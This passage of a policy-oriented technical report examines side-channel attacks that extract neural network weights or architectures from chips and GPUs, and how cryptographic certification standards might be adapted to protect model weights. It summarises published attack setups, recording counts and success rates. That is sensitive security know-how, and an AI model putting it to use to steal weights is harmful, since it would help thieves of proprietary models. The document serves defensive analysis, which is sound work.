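The second edition (2024) may not solve the false alarm problem. ISO's foreword lists updated test methods, a new introduction and numbered requirements as the main changes, but does not specifically mention error rates or corrections for long recordings. A buyer using the standard in a contract should specify both.

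### Common Criteria and attack ratings

The main alternative is for the laboratory to attack the product. Evaluations work this way under the Common Criteria, an international framework for checking vendors' security claims that is especially important for smart cards. An accredited laboratory does the work and a government agency oversees it, as in the CMVP.

*A Systematic Appraisal of Side Channel Evaluation Strategies* (Azouaoui, Bellizia and colleagues) explains how smart card evaluators rate attacks. They add up points for the time, expertise, equipment, knowledge of the product and access to samples that an attack requires. They score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of using it, then combine the scores. An attack that takes an expert months to develop but minutes to repeat therefore gets a different score from one that is slow every time.

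Common Criteria certificates also have an overall assurance level from 1 to 7, which describes how rigorously the laboratory checked the vendor's claims. A separate vulnerability assessment scale, from 1 to 5, is a better guide to the strength of the attackers that the product should resist.

An attack rating is closer to what a buyer wants to know than a leakage test result. A developer could use the rating to compare how hard it is to steal a model's weights from an accelerator with how hard it is to bribe an employee or hack the network. A leakage test doesn't measure that difficulty. Whitnall and Oswald warn against using the number of recordings in a leakage test to estimate how many an attacker would need, because an attacker who targets a specific weakness can often succeed with fewer.

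Azouaoui and colleagues give the example of AES software published by the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI. The software combined masking with a randomized order of operations, and early tests found no leakage in up to 100,000 recordings, the number used at Level 4. Two other researchers later needed fewer than 2,000 recordings to narrow the key down to about four billion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. They had the source code and had studied the device in advance while knowing its random values. The attack would have been substantially harder without those advantages.

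The leakage test found no difference between averages, and the later attack used more information than averages at single points. The attack's success therefore doesn't mean that the test malfunctioned, but a buyer who took the clean result as proof of security would have been badly wrong.

Attack-based evaluation has weaknesses too. A good rating covers only the attacks that were tried, and the laboratory's staff may lack the skill or time to find the best one. For smart cards, an industry group keeps a list of attacks that laboratories should attempt, but the list is confidential, so a buyer can't check what it leaves out. By contrast, anyone with a similar module and equipment can repeat a leakage test.

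Accelerators have no comparable history of evaluations to compile a list from. Azouaoui and colleagues favor an approach that would partly avoid this problem. The evaluator starts as the strongest possible attacker, with full knowledge of the design and control over the secrets, and then works out how much harder the attack becomes without each advantage. An accelerator vendor could provide this access in a private evaluation, but few laboratories are likely to have experience with such large chips.

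### What the test assumes

A leakage test is easiest to run when the algorithm is known, the tester can choose the inputs, and the module can repeat a short operation exactly. AES meets all of these conditions. Its design is public, the laboratory can choose both the key and the input, and each encryption is very short.

A developer may keep a model's structure secret, but a laboratory can test the accelerator with a public model or a single matrix multiplication instead. Deciding what to test is harder. ISO/IEC 17825 lists which kinds of attack apply to AES, RSA and other cryptographic functions, but it has no entry for a neural network layer. Someone would have to write one and specify matching test inputs.

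The tester can also choose inputs, and changing the secret, in this case the weights, may be easier than on a cryptographic module because accelerators accept whatever weights their users load. When testing a complete language model, the tester can choose the text but can't directly control the numbers that reach the deeper layers, because those depend on all the layers before them. Controlling them directly requires testing the layers separately.

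A laboratory also learns little from comparing fixed and random inputs on an unprotected accelerator. Most of the values a neural network computes depend on the input, so a sensitive enough test should find differences almost everywhere. An unprotected AES chip would fail for much the same reason. The laboratory could test for leakage of the weights more directly by keeping the input fixed and comparing one set of weights with random sets, but an unprotected accelerator would probably fail this test too. Either comparison would be more useful for checking whether masking or another protection works.

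The need for short, identical operations is the most serious obstacle. At Level 4, the 2016 limits allow 24 hours for 100,000 recordings, less than a second each. Suppose a model takes ten seconds to write an answer. Recording it 100,000 times would take 278 hours, nearly all of the 288 hours the standard allows for the full set of tests. At a billion readings per second, each recording would have ten billion points. If those points were independent, the 4.5 threshold would produce about 68,000 false alarms.

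A laboratory would therefore have to test small pieces of the calculation. This makes the work feasible, but the pieces may not represent the rest, particularly as a large model has billions of weights, compared with perhaps a few hundred bits in a key.

Even a small piece of the calculation is difficult to repeat exactly. Data center accelerators may change their clock speed with temperature and workload, and they often process several users' requests together. Recordings of the same calculation then no longer line up, which weakens the test. An accelerator could pass for this reason alone, even though an attacker with more time might realign the recordings. The vendor could help by providing a test mode with a fixed clock speed and no other work on the chip. ISO says that devices with a complex software stack should have different pass marks from simple ones.

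The standard requires leakage testing only while the module is performing a cryptographic operation, and it excludes emissions from keys traveling over an internal bus. This gap matters more for weights than for keys, because a large model's weights travel from memory to the accelerator throughout inference. A test with the same exclusion would miss one of the places where the weights are most exposed.

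### A leakage test of a neural network

Researchers have begun to apply leakage tests to neural networks, though on much smaller hardware. *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026) tested part of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, running on a microcontroller clocked at about 7 megahertz, hundreds of times slower than a data center accelerator. The program calculated the output of a single neuron by multiplying each of 784 inputs by its own weight and adding the results. As a protection, it performed the multiplications in a new random order each time.

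The team changed only the input for one chosen weight and kept the other 783 inputs the same. Some experiments compared two fixed values of that input, and others compared a fixed value with random ones. Each experiment used 25,000 recordings per set, and they alternated between the sets so that slow changes in the equipment would affect both equally.

Welch's t generally stayed close to the 4.5 threshold, and in one representative experiment it never crossed it. In that experiment, the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of readings rather than just the average, found leakage at three of the 108,300 sample points. Its threshold had the same false alarm rate per point as the 4.5 threshold for Welch's t.

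Three alarms are not strong evidence by themselves, because a recording of that length would produce about 0.7 false alarms on average if its points were independent. Mikulec and colleagues gave stronger evidence by using the flagged points in an attack, which recovered one of the four bytes representing the chosen weight. They needed tens of thousands of recordings, control over the input and advance knowledge of the range in which the weight lay.

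A scheme that relied on Welch's t alone could therefore have passed this program while part of a weight was recoverable. We can't tell from this result how a large accelerator would perform, because it processes many weights at once and their signals overlap. Nobody appears to have published a comparable leakage test of a large model on a data center accelerator, so pass marks for one can't yet be based on measurements.

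## What public research has recovered from accelerators

No published study appears to have recovered all the weights of a large trained model from a data center accelerator. Researchers have recovered weights from the first layers of small models on small devices. On larger hardware, they have mostly learned other things, such as a model's structure or which weights are zero.

The studies are hard to compare. In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) noted that the attacks depend heavily on the platform and make different assumptions about the attacker. Some assume an attacker who holds the device, chooses its inputs and owns an identical device to practice on, while others assume an attacker who only has an antenna in the next room.

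### Early work on microcontrollers and FPGAs

The first targets were microcontrollers, the small processors inside appliances and sensors. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small networks from two of them by measuring timing and electromagnetic emissions. *AI Attacks AI* (Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, 2025) explains that microcontrollers are easy targets because they carry out operations one after another. Each weight therefore affects the measurements at a different moment.

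Other researchers attacked FPGAs (field-programmable gate arrays), which are chips with circuits that the user can rearrange and that can process many weights at once. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) lists eight earlier studies that recovered weights, two on microcontrollers and six on FPGAs. In three of the FPGA studies, each weight could take only two values. The fastest chip with a known clock speed ran at 320 megahertz, several times slower than a data center accelerator.

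According to Gupta and colleagues, some early results were limited. One team simulated only the array of arithmetic units instead of attacking a complete accelerator. Another recovered some of the weights from Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a small plug-in accelerator, but relied on strong assumptions.

Attacks on microcontrollers have since become more precise. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) recovered the exact 32-bit value of a weight in 99% of trials with 171 recordings, and in every trial with 263 or more. The weight was one of 67 in a toy network, running on a processor at about 7 megahertz. The team chose the input that the weight multiplied, and had already taken 50,000 practice recordings on the same board using known weights.

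### Recovering a model's architecture

A model's architecture is the number, type and size of its layers and how they connect. It is easier to recover than the weights because each layer produces a sustained, characteristic pattern of chip activity, whereas a single weight affects the measured signal only slightly. Most attacks on weights assume the attacker already knows the architecture.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (2021) showed that a GPU's magnetic field reveals the steps of a network as it runs. The attacker had to place a sensor on the power cable inside the computer. Gupta and colleagues later measured the power use of NVDLA, an accelerator design that NVIDIA published, and recovered the layer settings of a small image-recognition network with more than 95% accuracy. They needed physical access and did not try to recover weights.

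In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) attacked Google's Edge TPU, a commercial product and a small relative of the TPUs in Google's data centers. NC State reported in its press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, that the technique could recreate a model "with 99.91% accuracy". This figure refers to the layer settings, so a thief would still have to find or train the weights.

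Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, removed the need to open the computer. Their system, ModelSpy, picks up a GPU's radio emissions with equipment that fits in a backpack. They tested it on five NVIDIA consumer GPUs running 260 networks that the system had not seen before. The attacker doesn't need to send the model inputs or know what kind of model it is, but does need recordings to train the system on, ideally from the same type of GPU.

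ModelSpy identified the layers with 97.6% accuracy on average and their settings with 94.0%. The first figure is the share of moments in a recording that the system assigned to the right type of layer, so longer-running layers count for more. The result is weaker when each layer counts equally, since correcting the recovered list of layers would require adding, removing or replacing entries equal to about 14% of the list on average.

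The antenna was one meter from the computer in these tests, although a press release on the study, AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna*, gives the 97.6% figure right after a range of six meters. Accuracy falls with distance, and in a separate test on one GPU it was 86.7% at five meters and 42.3% at seven. Accuracy stayed above 90% through walls of wood, glass or concrete, but dropped to an average of 70.5% when the team trained the system on one generation of GPUs and tested it on another.

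The networks Xiao and colleagues studied included variants of BERT, an early language model, and they recorded similar patterns from a GPU running Llama, Meta's more recent model. They did not attempt to recover weights or test a data center accelerator. Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, whose emissions would mix, and the team left that case to future work.

### Finding the zeros on a server processor

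Intel builds a unit called Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX) into its Xeon server processors to speed up matrix multiplication. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) found that AMX finishes sooner when more of the numbers it multiplies are zero, perhaps because it skips multiplications whose result it can predict. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 28% less time with all zeros than with none.

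In one study, the attacker was an ordinary program on the same server as the neural network, with no special privileges. It sent inputs through the network's normal interface and timed the responses, without needing the answers. After 50 minutes, it had correctly identified which of 64 weights were zero. The success rate after five minutes was 60%.

This is the only result here about weights on a processor designed for servers. The attacker needed no measuring equipment, and Intel confirmed the findings. But the network had only one layer, and the attack didn't reveal the value of any nonzero weight. In a deeper network, the response time would combine the delays of many layers, and Dizani and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could separate them.

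Other studies have recovered information about the data instead of the weights. *GateBleed* (2025), which also used AMX timing, inferred whether particular data was in a model's training set and which specialized part of a model, or "expert", handled a request. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovered users' prompts to language models on small devices and the models' responses. These attacks threaten users' privacy, but they don't give the attacker a copy of the model.

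### BarraCUDA and the first weights from a GPU

Before BarraCUDA, published physical attacks on GPUs had recovered only model architectures, not weights. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues attacked two of NVIDIA's Jetson modules, small computers with a built-in GPU that companies put in products such as drones and smart cameras. The attacker must have the device, open it, hold a probe close to the chip, know the model's architecture and practice on identical hardware. For the Jetson Nano, the attacker must also know the model's inputs, and for the newer Orin Nano, where the weights were 8-bit integers, be able to choose those inputs.

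| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the weights | 16-bit floating point | 8-bit integer |
| Layers recovered | 2 | 1 |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |
| Most recordings needed | 20 million | 3 million |
| Time to collect the recordings | 10 days | 1 day |

The recovered parameters are weights and, on the Jetson Nano, some of the constants that a layer adds to its sums. They are only a small fraction of the millions of parameters in EfficientNet, the practical image-recognition network that the team attacked. The team filled the network with random weights instead of training it, which turned out to matter.

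After collecting and aligning the recordings, the team needed five or six minutes of computing for each weight, though many computers could share this work. They concluded that they lacked the resources to extract a full model but that a well-funded company or state would have them. They did not test a data center GPU, but they expected the attack to work on one and to require more resources, because these chips have many more processing units to measure. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and recommended that users prevent physical access.

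The 20 million recordings are 200 times the number that the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 17825 allowed at Level 4. A Jetson might still fail the Level 4 test, because a leakage test usually needs far fewer recordings than an attack. BarraCUDA used a version of TVLA to find where and when each weight leaked. The comparison shows that researchers will collect many more recordings than a certification laboratory would if the target interests them enough.

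### Kraken, tensor cores and language models

BarraCUDA attacked the GPU's general-purpose units, but large models run mainly on tensor cores, which are built for matrix multiplication. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from tensor cores for the first time, in two very different experiments.

The first used a Jetson Orin Nano with a probe close to the exposed chip. The team recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, but did not recover the second layer. They chose inputs so that each result depended on only one weight. On average, they needed between 100,000 and 300,000 recordings, although the GPU ran faster than in the BarraCUDA experiments on the same type of module. For one weight, a refinement reduced this to just over 10,000. The improvement came mainly from a better understanding of how GPUs and neural networks use each weight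 many times.

The second experiment used an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a language model with about a billion weights. The antenna was 100 centimeters from the chip, with a pane of glass in between. The team tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer, assuming the attacker already knew the seven weights before it. That left 5,106 possible values for each weight. After two million recordings, the correct value ranked first in one matrix, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

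The experiment identified one weight and greatly narrowed down two others, with a lot of help. Horvath and colleagues call it a proof of concept and say exploiting the leakage is "not yet practical". They also say a key technique from the first experiment doesn't work on language models, because an attacker can choose the words but not the exact numbers that represent them inside the model.

Their distant attacker aims to recover only the weights a company has added to a public model, which is a more modest goal than stealing a frontier model. Many companies adapt public models with a method called LoRA, which trains only a small set of additional weights. Because the attacker can download the public model, recovering the additions would take much less work than recovering every weight, but the team did not demonstrate it.

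The same experiment tested the RTX 4090 for leakage of one weight. The team reported leakage with 300,000 recordings, three times the old Level 4 limit, so a laboratory that stopped at 100,000 might have passed the card.

### Why whole models are harder than a few layers

Most of the studies that recovered weights stopped after one or two layers. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) investigated what would happen if an attacker continued through the later layers. As far as they know, no earlier attack had recovered every layer of a trained model of realistic depth, even from a small device. Three of the team had also worked on both BarraCUDA and Kraken.

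They simulated the attack instead of measuring a chip, which let them give the attacker perfect recordings with no noise. They then counted how many recordings it took to build a copy about as accurate as the original:

| Target | Layers | Noise-free recordings needed |
|---|---|---|
| AES key, for comparison | 1 | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image-recognition network | 8 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 20,000 |
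| ResNet-18 | 21 | More than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are image-recognition networks from the mid-2010s, tiny by current standards. The attack on ResNet-18 failed even with 200,000 recordings and over $5,000 of computing. The number of recordings needed grew exponentially with the number of layers, while the total number of weights had little effect. This would make a large language model harder to extract, since even GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, each more complicated than a layer in these networks.

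One cause is that a neural network gradually discards information. A network that recognizes cats must give the same answer for many different pictures of cats, so the numbers in its deeper layers vary less from one input to the next. The attacker depends on that variation to tell one possible weight from another. A cipher such as AES instead scrambles its input so thoroughly that even similar inputs soon produce very different values.

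The other cause is rounding. In the 16-bit format that many models use, the next number after 8 is 8.0078125. If a layer's running total is 8 and the next multiplication gives either 0.002 or 0.003, the chip stores 8 in both cases. Two different weights can therefore produce identical signals, so an attacker can't tell them apart even with a perfect recording. Rounding affects exact recovery most. For a simple network, exact recovery could take more than 150,000 noise-free recordings, compared with the 5,000 needed for an accurate copy.

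Real recordings contain noise, and even a little noise raised the number of recordings needed about a hundredfold. To choose a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues first reproduced the BarraCUDA setting, with random weights and an attacker who was given the correct values of all earlier weights. With 12.24 million recordings, this attacker recovered 86% of the weights in the first layer and 76% in the second. When the researchers then used a trained network and let the attacker's mistakes carry forward, recovery fell to 34% in the first layer and under 2% in the second.

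This seriously weakens BarraCUDA's suggestion that a state has the resources to extract a whole model. The 2023 estimate assumed that deeper layers would not need more recordings, but the simulation indicates that they do, at least for trained models with floating-point weights and this type of attack. Qaiss and colleagues did not test integer weights, which may be easier to recover.

### Is recovery at frontier scale feasible?

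Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, thinks that recovering all the weights of a large language model, or even a smaller vision model, through a side channel "may be too ambitious". Rakin gave this personal view in an April 2026 post on *Computer Architecture Today*, the blog of the Association for Computing Machinery's computer architecture group (ACM SIGARCH). Attacks have often recovered a model's architecture, but no existing side channel can reliably recover billions of weights.

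Rakin doesn't conclude in the post that models are safe, and recommends that researchers look for coarse information about the weights, such as their signs or the proportion that are zero, and use it to help train a model that behaves like the original. An attack could then succeed without recovering most of the exact weights.

The opposing view is that attacks improve, so a failed attack today is weak evidence that later ones will fail. Published research gives this some support. Researchers were attacking microcontrollers in 2019, recovered weights from a GPU in 2023, and by 2026 had moved on to tensor cores, with fewer recordings. Attacks that recover a model's architecture first used a sensor on the power cable and later an antenna behind a wall. Cryptography has similar examples, such as the ANSSI software that passed its early leakage tests before two researchers broke it.

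But these improvements mostly made it easier to recover an individual weight or to measure from further away, and did not overcome the problem of depth. Better equipment would reduce noise, but the attack on ResNet-18 failed even without noise. Qaiss and colleagues therefore think that practical recovery of a full model will require new techniques, not just more and better measurements.

New techniques may still improve these attacks. Kraken's gain over BarraCUDA came largely from a new technique, and Qaiss and colleagues could extract VGG-11 only after improving the standard method. They also matched the noise in their simulation to the BarraCUDA measurements, not to Kraken's more efficient attack. The simulation is good evidence about the methods they tried, but it doesn't establish a limit for future methods.

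Nobody appears to have published a serious attempt to recover weights from a data center accelerator by measuring its power use or emissions. That may be because academic teams prefer hardware that is cheap and easy to open. Intelligence agencies have larger budgets and little reason to publish any attempts they make.

The public evidence suggests that stealing a complete frontier model this way is not feasible now, and that an attacker with this much access would probably have easier options. Only about three years separate BarraCUDA from Kraken, so this may not stay true for the whole five-year life of a certificate. A scheme for accelerators would need a way to shorten or withdraw a certificate if someone solved the problem of depth.

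### Two hard cases for the definition

By definition, a non-invasive attack makes no physical contact inside the module's boundary, so whether the probe attack in BarraCUDA qualifies depends on where that boundary is. If the boundary is the chip, holding a probe above it is non-invasive. If the boundary is the device's case, the attacker has to break through it first, so the attack also involves physical tampering.

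The AMX attack involves no physical contact or measuring equipment. It uses timing, one of the side channels that FIPS 140-3 covers, so on a literal reading it is non-invasive. But the definition seems to be written for an attacker outside the module, and this attacker's program may run on the same processor as the model. If the processor is the module, the attacker is already inside the boundary. Rules for physical contact barely cover this situation, which is common in cloud data centers where customers share machines.

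The timing test in ISO/IEC 17825 might or might not catch the leak. Dizani and colleagues measured a significant difference only when AMX had been idle for a while before the multiplication. A laboratory that repeated the operation without a break, as it might do to save time, would keep AMX active and see little or no difference. A test for accelerators should therefore cover both idle and busy hardware, and let the tester run software alongside the model.

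ModelSpy is plainly non-invasive, since its antenna can be on the other side of a wall, but who should prevent the attack is less clear. FIPS 140-3 certification covers a module, while the signal that reaches the next room also depends on the computer's case, the walls and the distance. Horvath and colleagues note that metal shielding would solve the long-distance problem, and a data center could install it without changing the accelerator. The TEMPEST standards, which cover buildings as well as equipment, fit this case better than a test of the chip alone.

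ModelSpy recovers a model's architecture, which a test of the weights would overlook. A laboratory could compare an accelerator's emissions for different sets of weights in the same architecture, find no difference and pass the accelerator, even though the emissions reveal every layer of the model. The leak counts as a failure only if the developer has declared the architecture secret. The existing standard can't settle this, because it lists only keys, passwords and similar data as secrets.

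## How model weights differ from cryptographic keys

FIPS 140-3's definition of critical security parameters doesn't cover model weights, and weights behave so differently from keys that some of the rules for these parameters would be wrong for weights. Declaring weights critical security parameters would still be the simplest way to bring them under the standard, because the existing rules on leakage, storage and erasure would then apply without new ones being written.

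### What counts as a critical security parameter

ISO/IEC 19790:2012, which FIPS 140-3 adopts, defines a critical security parameter as security-related information, such as keys, passwords and PINs, whose disclosure or alteration could compromise a module's security. It also defines a compromise partly as the disclosure of critical security parameters, so the two definitions are circular. In practice, readers have to use the examples and the words "security-related" to decide what counts as a critical security parameter.

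The category includes more than keys. atsec (2024) lists the internal state of a random number generator, hashes (scrambled forms) of passwords, and intermediate values from key generation. NIST's glossary entry for *critical security parameter (CSP)* adds shared secrets and secret salts, which are random values mixed into a calculation. Learning any of these may help someone find a key or password, and then reach whatever the module protects.

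Weights don't fit this pattern. Suppose a hardware security module holds the key to an encrypted file of weights, and a thief gets the weights from somewhere else. The module's keys are still secret and its encryption still works, so its security is intact. The weights are data the module helps to protect, like the payments a bank's module authorizes. The 2025 edition of the ISO/IEC standard rewords the definition but still ties it to the security of a cryptographic module.

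The leakage clause also focuses on critical security parameters. The draft of FIPS 140-3 described non-invasive attacks as attempts to learn a module's critical security parameters (NIST, 2009). The draft defined a compromise more broadly, as the disclosure of "sensitive data", which would have made it easier to argue that the standard should cover model weights, but the definition in the final version of FIPS 140-3 is narrower.

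### Size

A strong key has 256 bits. A model with 100 billion weights at 8 bits each has 800 billion bits (100 gigabytes), about three billion times as many.

Model weights are much larger than cryptographic keys, which mostly makes them easier to protect. RAND expects the size of frontier models to make theft easier to monitor or prevent. Slow leaks also matter less. At one bit per second, a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes, while 800 billion bits of weights would take about 25,000 years.

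But a thief may not need all 800 billion bits. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) report in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an intruder could shrink a model's weights 16 to 100 times with little loss by accepting a resource-intensive restoration step afterwards. The evidence for 16 times is more direct because it comes from a complete test on a model with 1.5 billion weights. If 100 times were possible for our example, the 100 billion weights would shrink from 1.6 trillion bits in a 16-bit format to 16 billion, which is still about 60 million times the size of a key.

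Brown and colleagues considered an intruder who already has the weights and needs to smuggle them out over a network. Someone measuring a chip can't get a compressed copy, but the result still suggests that a useful copy contains much less information than the file size implies.

The size of model weights also has a drawback for the defender, because more hardware needs protection. A key fits in a small circuit that a vendor can shield or redesign at modest cost, but 100 gigabytes of weights fill whole memory chips and pass through nearly every arithmetic unit on the accelerator.

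### Partial and approximate copies

An attacker can often complete a partly leaked key by search, because every bit they learn halves the number of possibilities. If 216 bits of a 256-bit key leak, about 1.1 trillion possibilities remain, and a computer testing a billion per second would try them all in under 20 minutes. It therefore makes sense to treat even a small key leak as serious. However, a key with one wrong bit is useless until the attacker corrects it.

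A thief can't fill in billions of missing weights by trial and error, but can tolerate a lot of inaccuracy in the weights. The best evidence for this tolerance comes from quantization, in which engineers store each weight with fewer bits to save memory. *Towards Green AI* (2026) found that 8-bit versions of several language models kept almost all of their accuracy. Results at 4 bits depended on the method and the task, and larger models generally lost less accuracy.

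*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) quantized four models of 8 to 70 billion weights to between 3.30 and 4.72 bits per weight, and they kept at least 99% of their average benchmark accuracy. Matching the original models' output probabilities almost exactly took about 5 to 6.6 bits per weight. A leakage criterion that counted only exactly recovered weights would therefore miss a thief who had good approximations of all of them.

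Research on pruning, which removes weights, gives some idea of how useful an incomplete copy might be. Many large models contain "experts", groups of weights that the model uses only for some inputs. *REAP the Experts* (2025) reported high accuracy on a wide range of text-generation tasks after pruning experts. *Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) applied the same method to commercial tasks in several languages and found clearer limits. Removing a quarter of the experts from a model with 30 billion weights did little harm outside text generation. Removing half lowered scores on two writing tasks by 22 and 25 percentage points.

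The share of weights a thief holds can also be misleading, because a few weights may matter far more than the rest. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set a few of these weights to zero in OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose 3,663-fold, and its accuracy on four-choice questions fell to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Perplexity rose similarly in four other models. In five more models, zeroing weights chosen only by their magnitude had no measurable effect.

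Compression results probably overstate what an attacker could do with a leak of the same size. Engineers compressing a model have all of it and choose what to discard, while an attacker gets whatever the chip leaks, with errors that may build up from layer to layer, as they did in the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than all of it, but don't test this. Because models tolerate errors, a small leak is less dangerous for weights than for a key, but a large, imprecise leak is more dangerous.

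### Replacement

The owner of a leaked key can revoke it, erase it and create a new one almost immediately. The new key protects whatever the owner encrypts next, but an attacker who has stored old encrypted messages can still read them with the leaked key.

A developer can't revoke stolen weights as it could a compromised key. Erasing its own copies doesn't affect the stolen one, which works as well as before even after the developer has trained a better model. The stolen model's commercial value will fall as rivals improve, but anyone who wants to misuse it can keep doing so. Brown and colleagues found that forensic watermarks, hidden marks that help an owner trace a stolen copy, require few resources and are reasonably robust. A watermark may help an investigation or a lawsuit, but it can't disable the stolen model.

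This makes weights harder to protect, because developers must rely entirely on preventing theft. A bank can accept a small risk of losing a key if it can detect the loss and replace the key within hours. A developer that detects the theft of its weights learns something useful but can't repair the loss.

### Repeated use

Keys and weights both stay the same while a chip handles many inputs, which lets an attacker average out the noise in recordings. A key's owner can limit this by changing the key. If it changes every day, the attacker has only one day of recordings for each key. Weights may stay in service for a year. Averaging reduces noise by the square root of the number of recordings, so a year of recordings would reveal a signal about one nineteenth as strong as the weakest one detectable from a single day.

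Language models reuse their weights for each word or part of a word they generate, which adds to the exposure. Popular models also run on many accelerators at once, so an attacker can look for the least protected machine. By contrast, each device can have its own cryptographic key, so breaking into one device doesn't expose the keys on other devices.

Updating a model does not limit the damage from leaks as well as changing a key does. *ZipLLM* (2025), which compared related models to store them more efficiently, reports that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) leaves most weights nearly unchanged. Much of what an attacker had learned before an update would therefore still be approximately right afterwards. Leaked information accumulates over the model's life unless the hardware refreshes something else, such as the random shares used in masking.

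### "Weights are secrets, so the standard fits"

The claims that model weights are secrets and that FIPS 140-3 protects secrets both need qualifying, and so does the conclusion that the standard can be applied to weights without changes.

Many developers publish their model weights, and RAND sees no value in securing individual copies of a published model. This is easy to handle, because cryptography also has both public and private keys. A scheme could require developers to declare which weights are secret and protect only those.

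The standard also doesn't directly protect every secret a module handles. If a hardware security module decrypts a confidential contract, the leakage clause sets no requirements for the contract because it isn't a critical security parameter. The standard protects the contract indirectly, by protecting the key.

Amending the definition of a critical security parameter to include weights would be awkward for the CMVP. Under FIPS 140-3, the program may modify the international standard's annexes and test requirements, but the definition is in the main text. A private buyer would have more freedom, since a contract can require the laboratory to treat weights as critical security parameters.

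Even then, the standard's rules for keys might not all suit model weights. Encrypting secrets in transit and checking who may load them are sensible for both. But the standard also has rules for split knowledge, where several people each enter part of a key, and these make little sense for a 100-gigabyte file.

The biggest mismatch is in the leakage test, which fails a module for any detectable dependence on the secret. That is reasonable for a 256-bit key, because an attacker who recovers part of the key can work out the rest. Applied to weights, the same rule would probably fail every fast accelerator, including those whose leakage nobody knows how to turn into a working model. Erring on the side of strictness would be easier to defend if certification were compulsory. AI developers can ignore a voluntary standard that no competitive chip meets, in which case it would not protect their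 weights.

### A secret fine-tune of an open model

When a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, the original weights are public and only the changes are secret. The original weights resemble what the standard calls a "public security parameter", such as a public key. ISO/IEC treats tampering with such a parameter as a compromise, but not disclosing it.

The secret part of a model can be much smaller than the whole. *BitDelta* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) reduced the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original to about one bit per weight, with little loss, in models of up to 70 billion weights. The fine-tuning method LoRA usually trains millions of numbers instead of billions, and the Kraken team saw the weights it adds as a realistic target.

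*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) reports a far more extreme case, in which training only 13 numbers raised an open model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 76% to 91%. At 16 bits each, the numbers take up 208 bits, less than a single strong key.

| Secret | Approximate size in bits | Size relative to a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
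| 13-number fine-tune | 208 | 0.8 |
| Smallest standard LoRA for a model with 8 billion weights | 48 million | 190,000 |
| One-bit difference for a model with 70 billion weights | 70 billion | 270 million |
| 100 billion weights at 8 bits each | 800 billion | 3 billion |

The 13-number result depended on reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and receives a reward for correct answers. Training on worked examples needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities a model already has, so such a small update may contain little that a company would pay to protect.

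A leakage limit based on the size of the whole model would be useless when only a small part of the model is secret, because that part could leak completely without approaching the limit. A developer using the scheme would have to declare which part is secret and how small it could be. For a very small fine-tune, the strict rule for keys is safer.

### A leak of the architecture only

ModelSpy recovered a model's layers from radio emissions but none of its weights. Under the logic of FIPS 140-3, this wouldn't count as a failure of protection, because approved encryption methods such as AES are public and their security depends only on the key. Treating a model's architecture like the design of a cipher would mean assuming that the attacker already knows it.

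Some developers consider their architectures valuable secrets. A limit measured in bits would not protect them, because a description of a model's layers could fit on a page or two. RAND points out that an engineer could leave with the architecture memorized, and that many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. Expensive changes to a chip would therefore block only one of several ways the architecture could leak, and perhaps not the easiest.

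The best default is probably to test, as in cryptography, whether the weights stay secret from someone who knows the architecture. A developer could also declare the architecture secret and pay for a separate test, which would compare emissions from different architectures instead of different weights.

### The key that encrypts stored weights

A key that encrypts weights on disk is an ordinary cryptographic key. It is a critical security parameter under the existing definition, and FIPS 140 applies unchanged to the module that holds it. A developer could buy a validated hardware security module today to store such a key.

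This key deserves strong protection, since anyone who has both the key and the encrypted file has the whole model. It is also much easier to manage than the weights, because the developer can change it regularly and can make every stored copy encrypted under it unreadable by erasing the key's 256 bits.

A FIPS 140 certificate covers little of what happens after the module releases the key or decrypts the file. The weights then go to the accelerator, whose arithmetic units may leak them. A vendor could honestly advertise "FIPS-validated encryption of model weights" for a system whose accelerator nobody has tested for leakage. Validation does not require a laboratory to test the module for leakage either.

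### What the pass criterion would have to say

For the weight-encryption key and very small fine-tunes, the laboratory could apply the familiar criterion of no detectable leakage in a stated number of recordings. This criterion is simple and doesn't require the laboratory to guess how skilled an attacker might be.

For a full set of weights, it would make more sense to limit how much can leak over a given period. This would also suit NIST's stated aim of making an attack cost more than the attacker could gain, because weights could leak too slowly to be worth collecting. The limit would need to cover every accelerator that runs the weights, for as long as they are in use.

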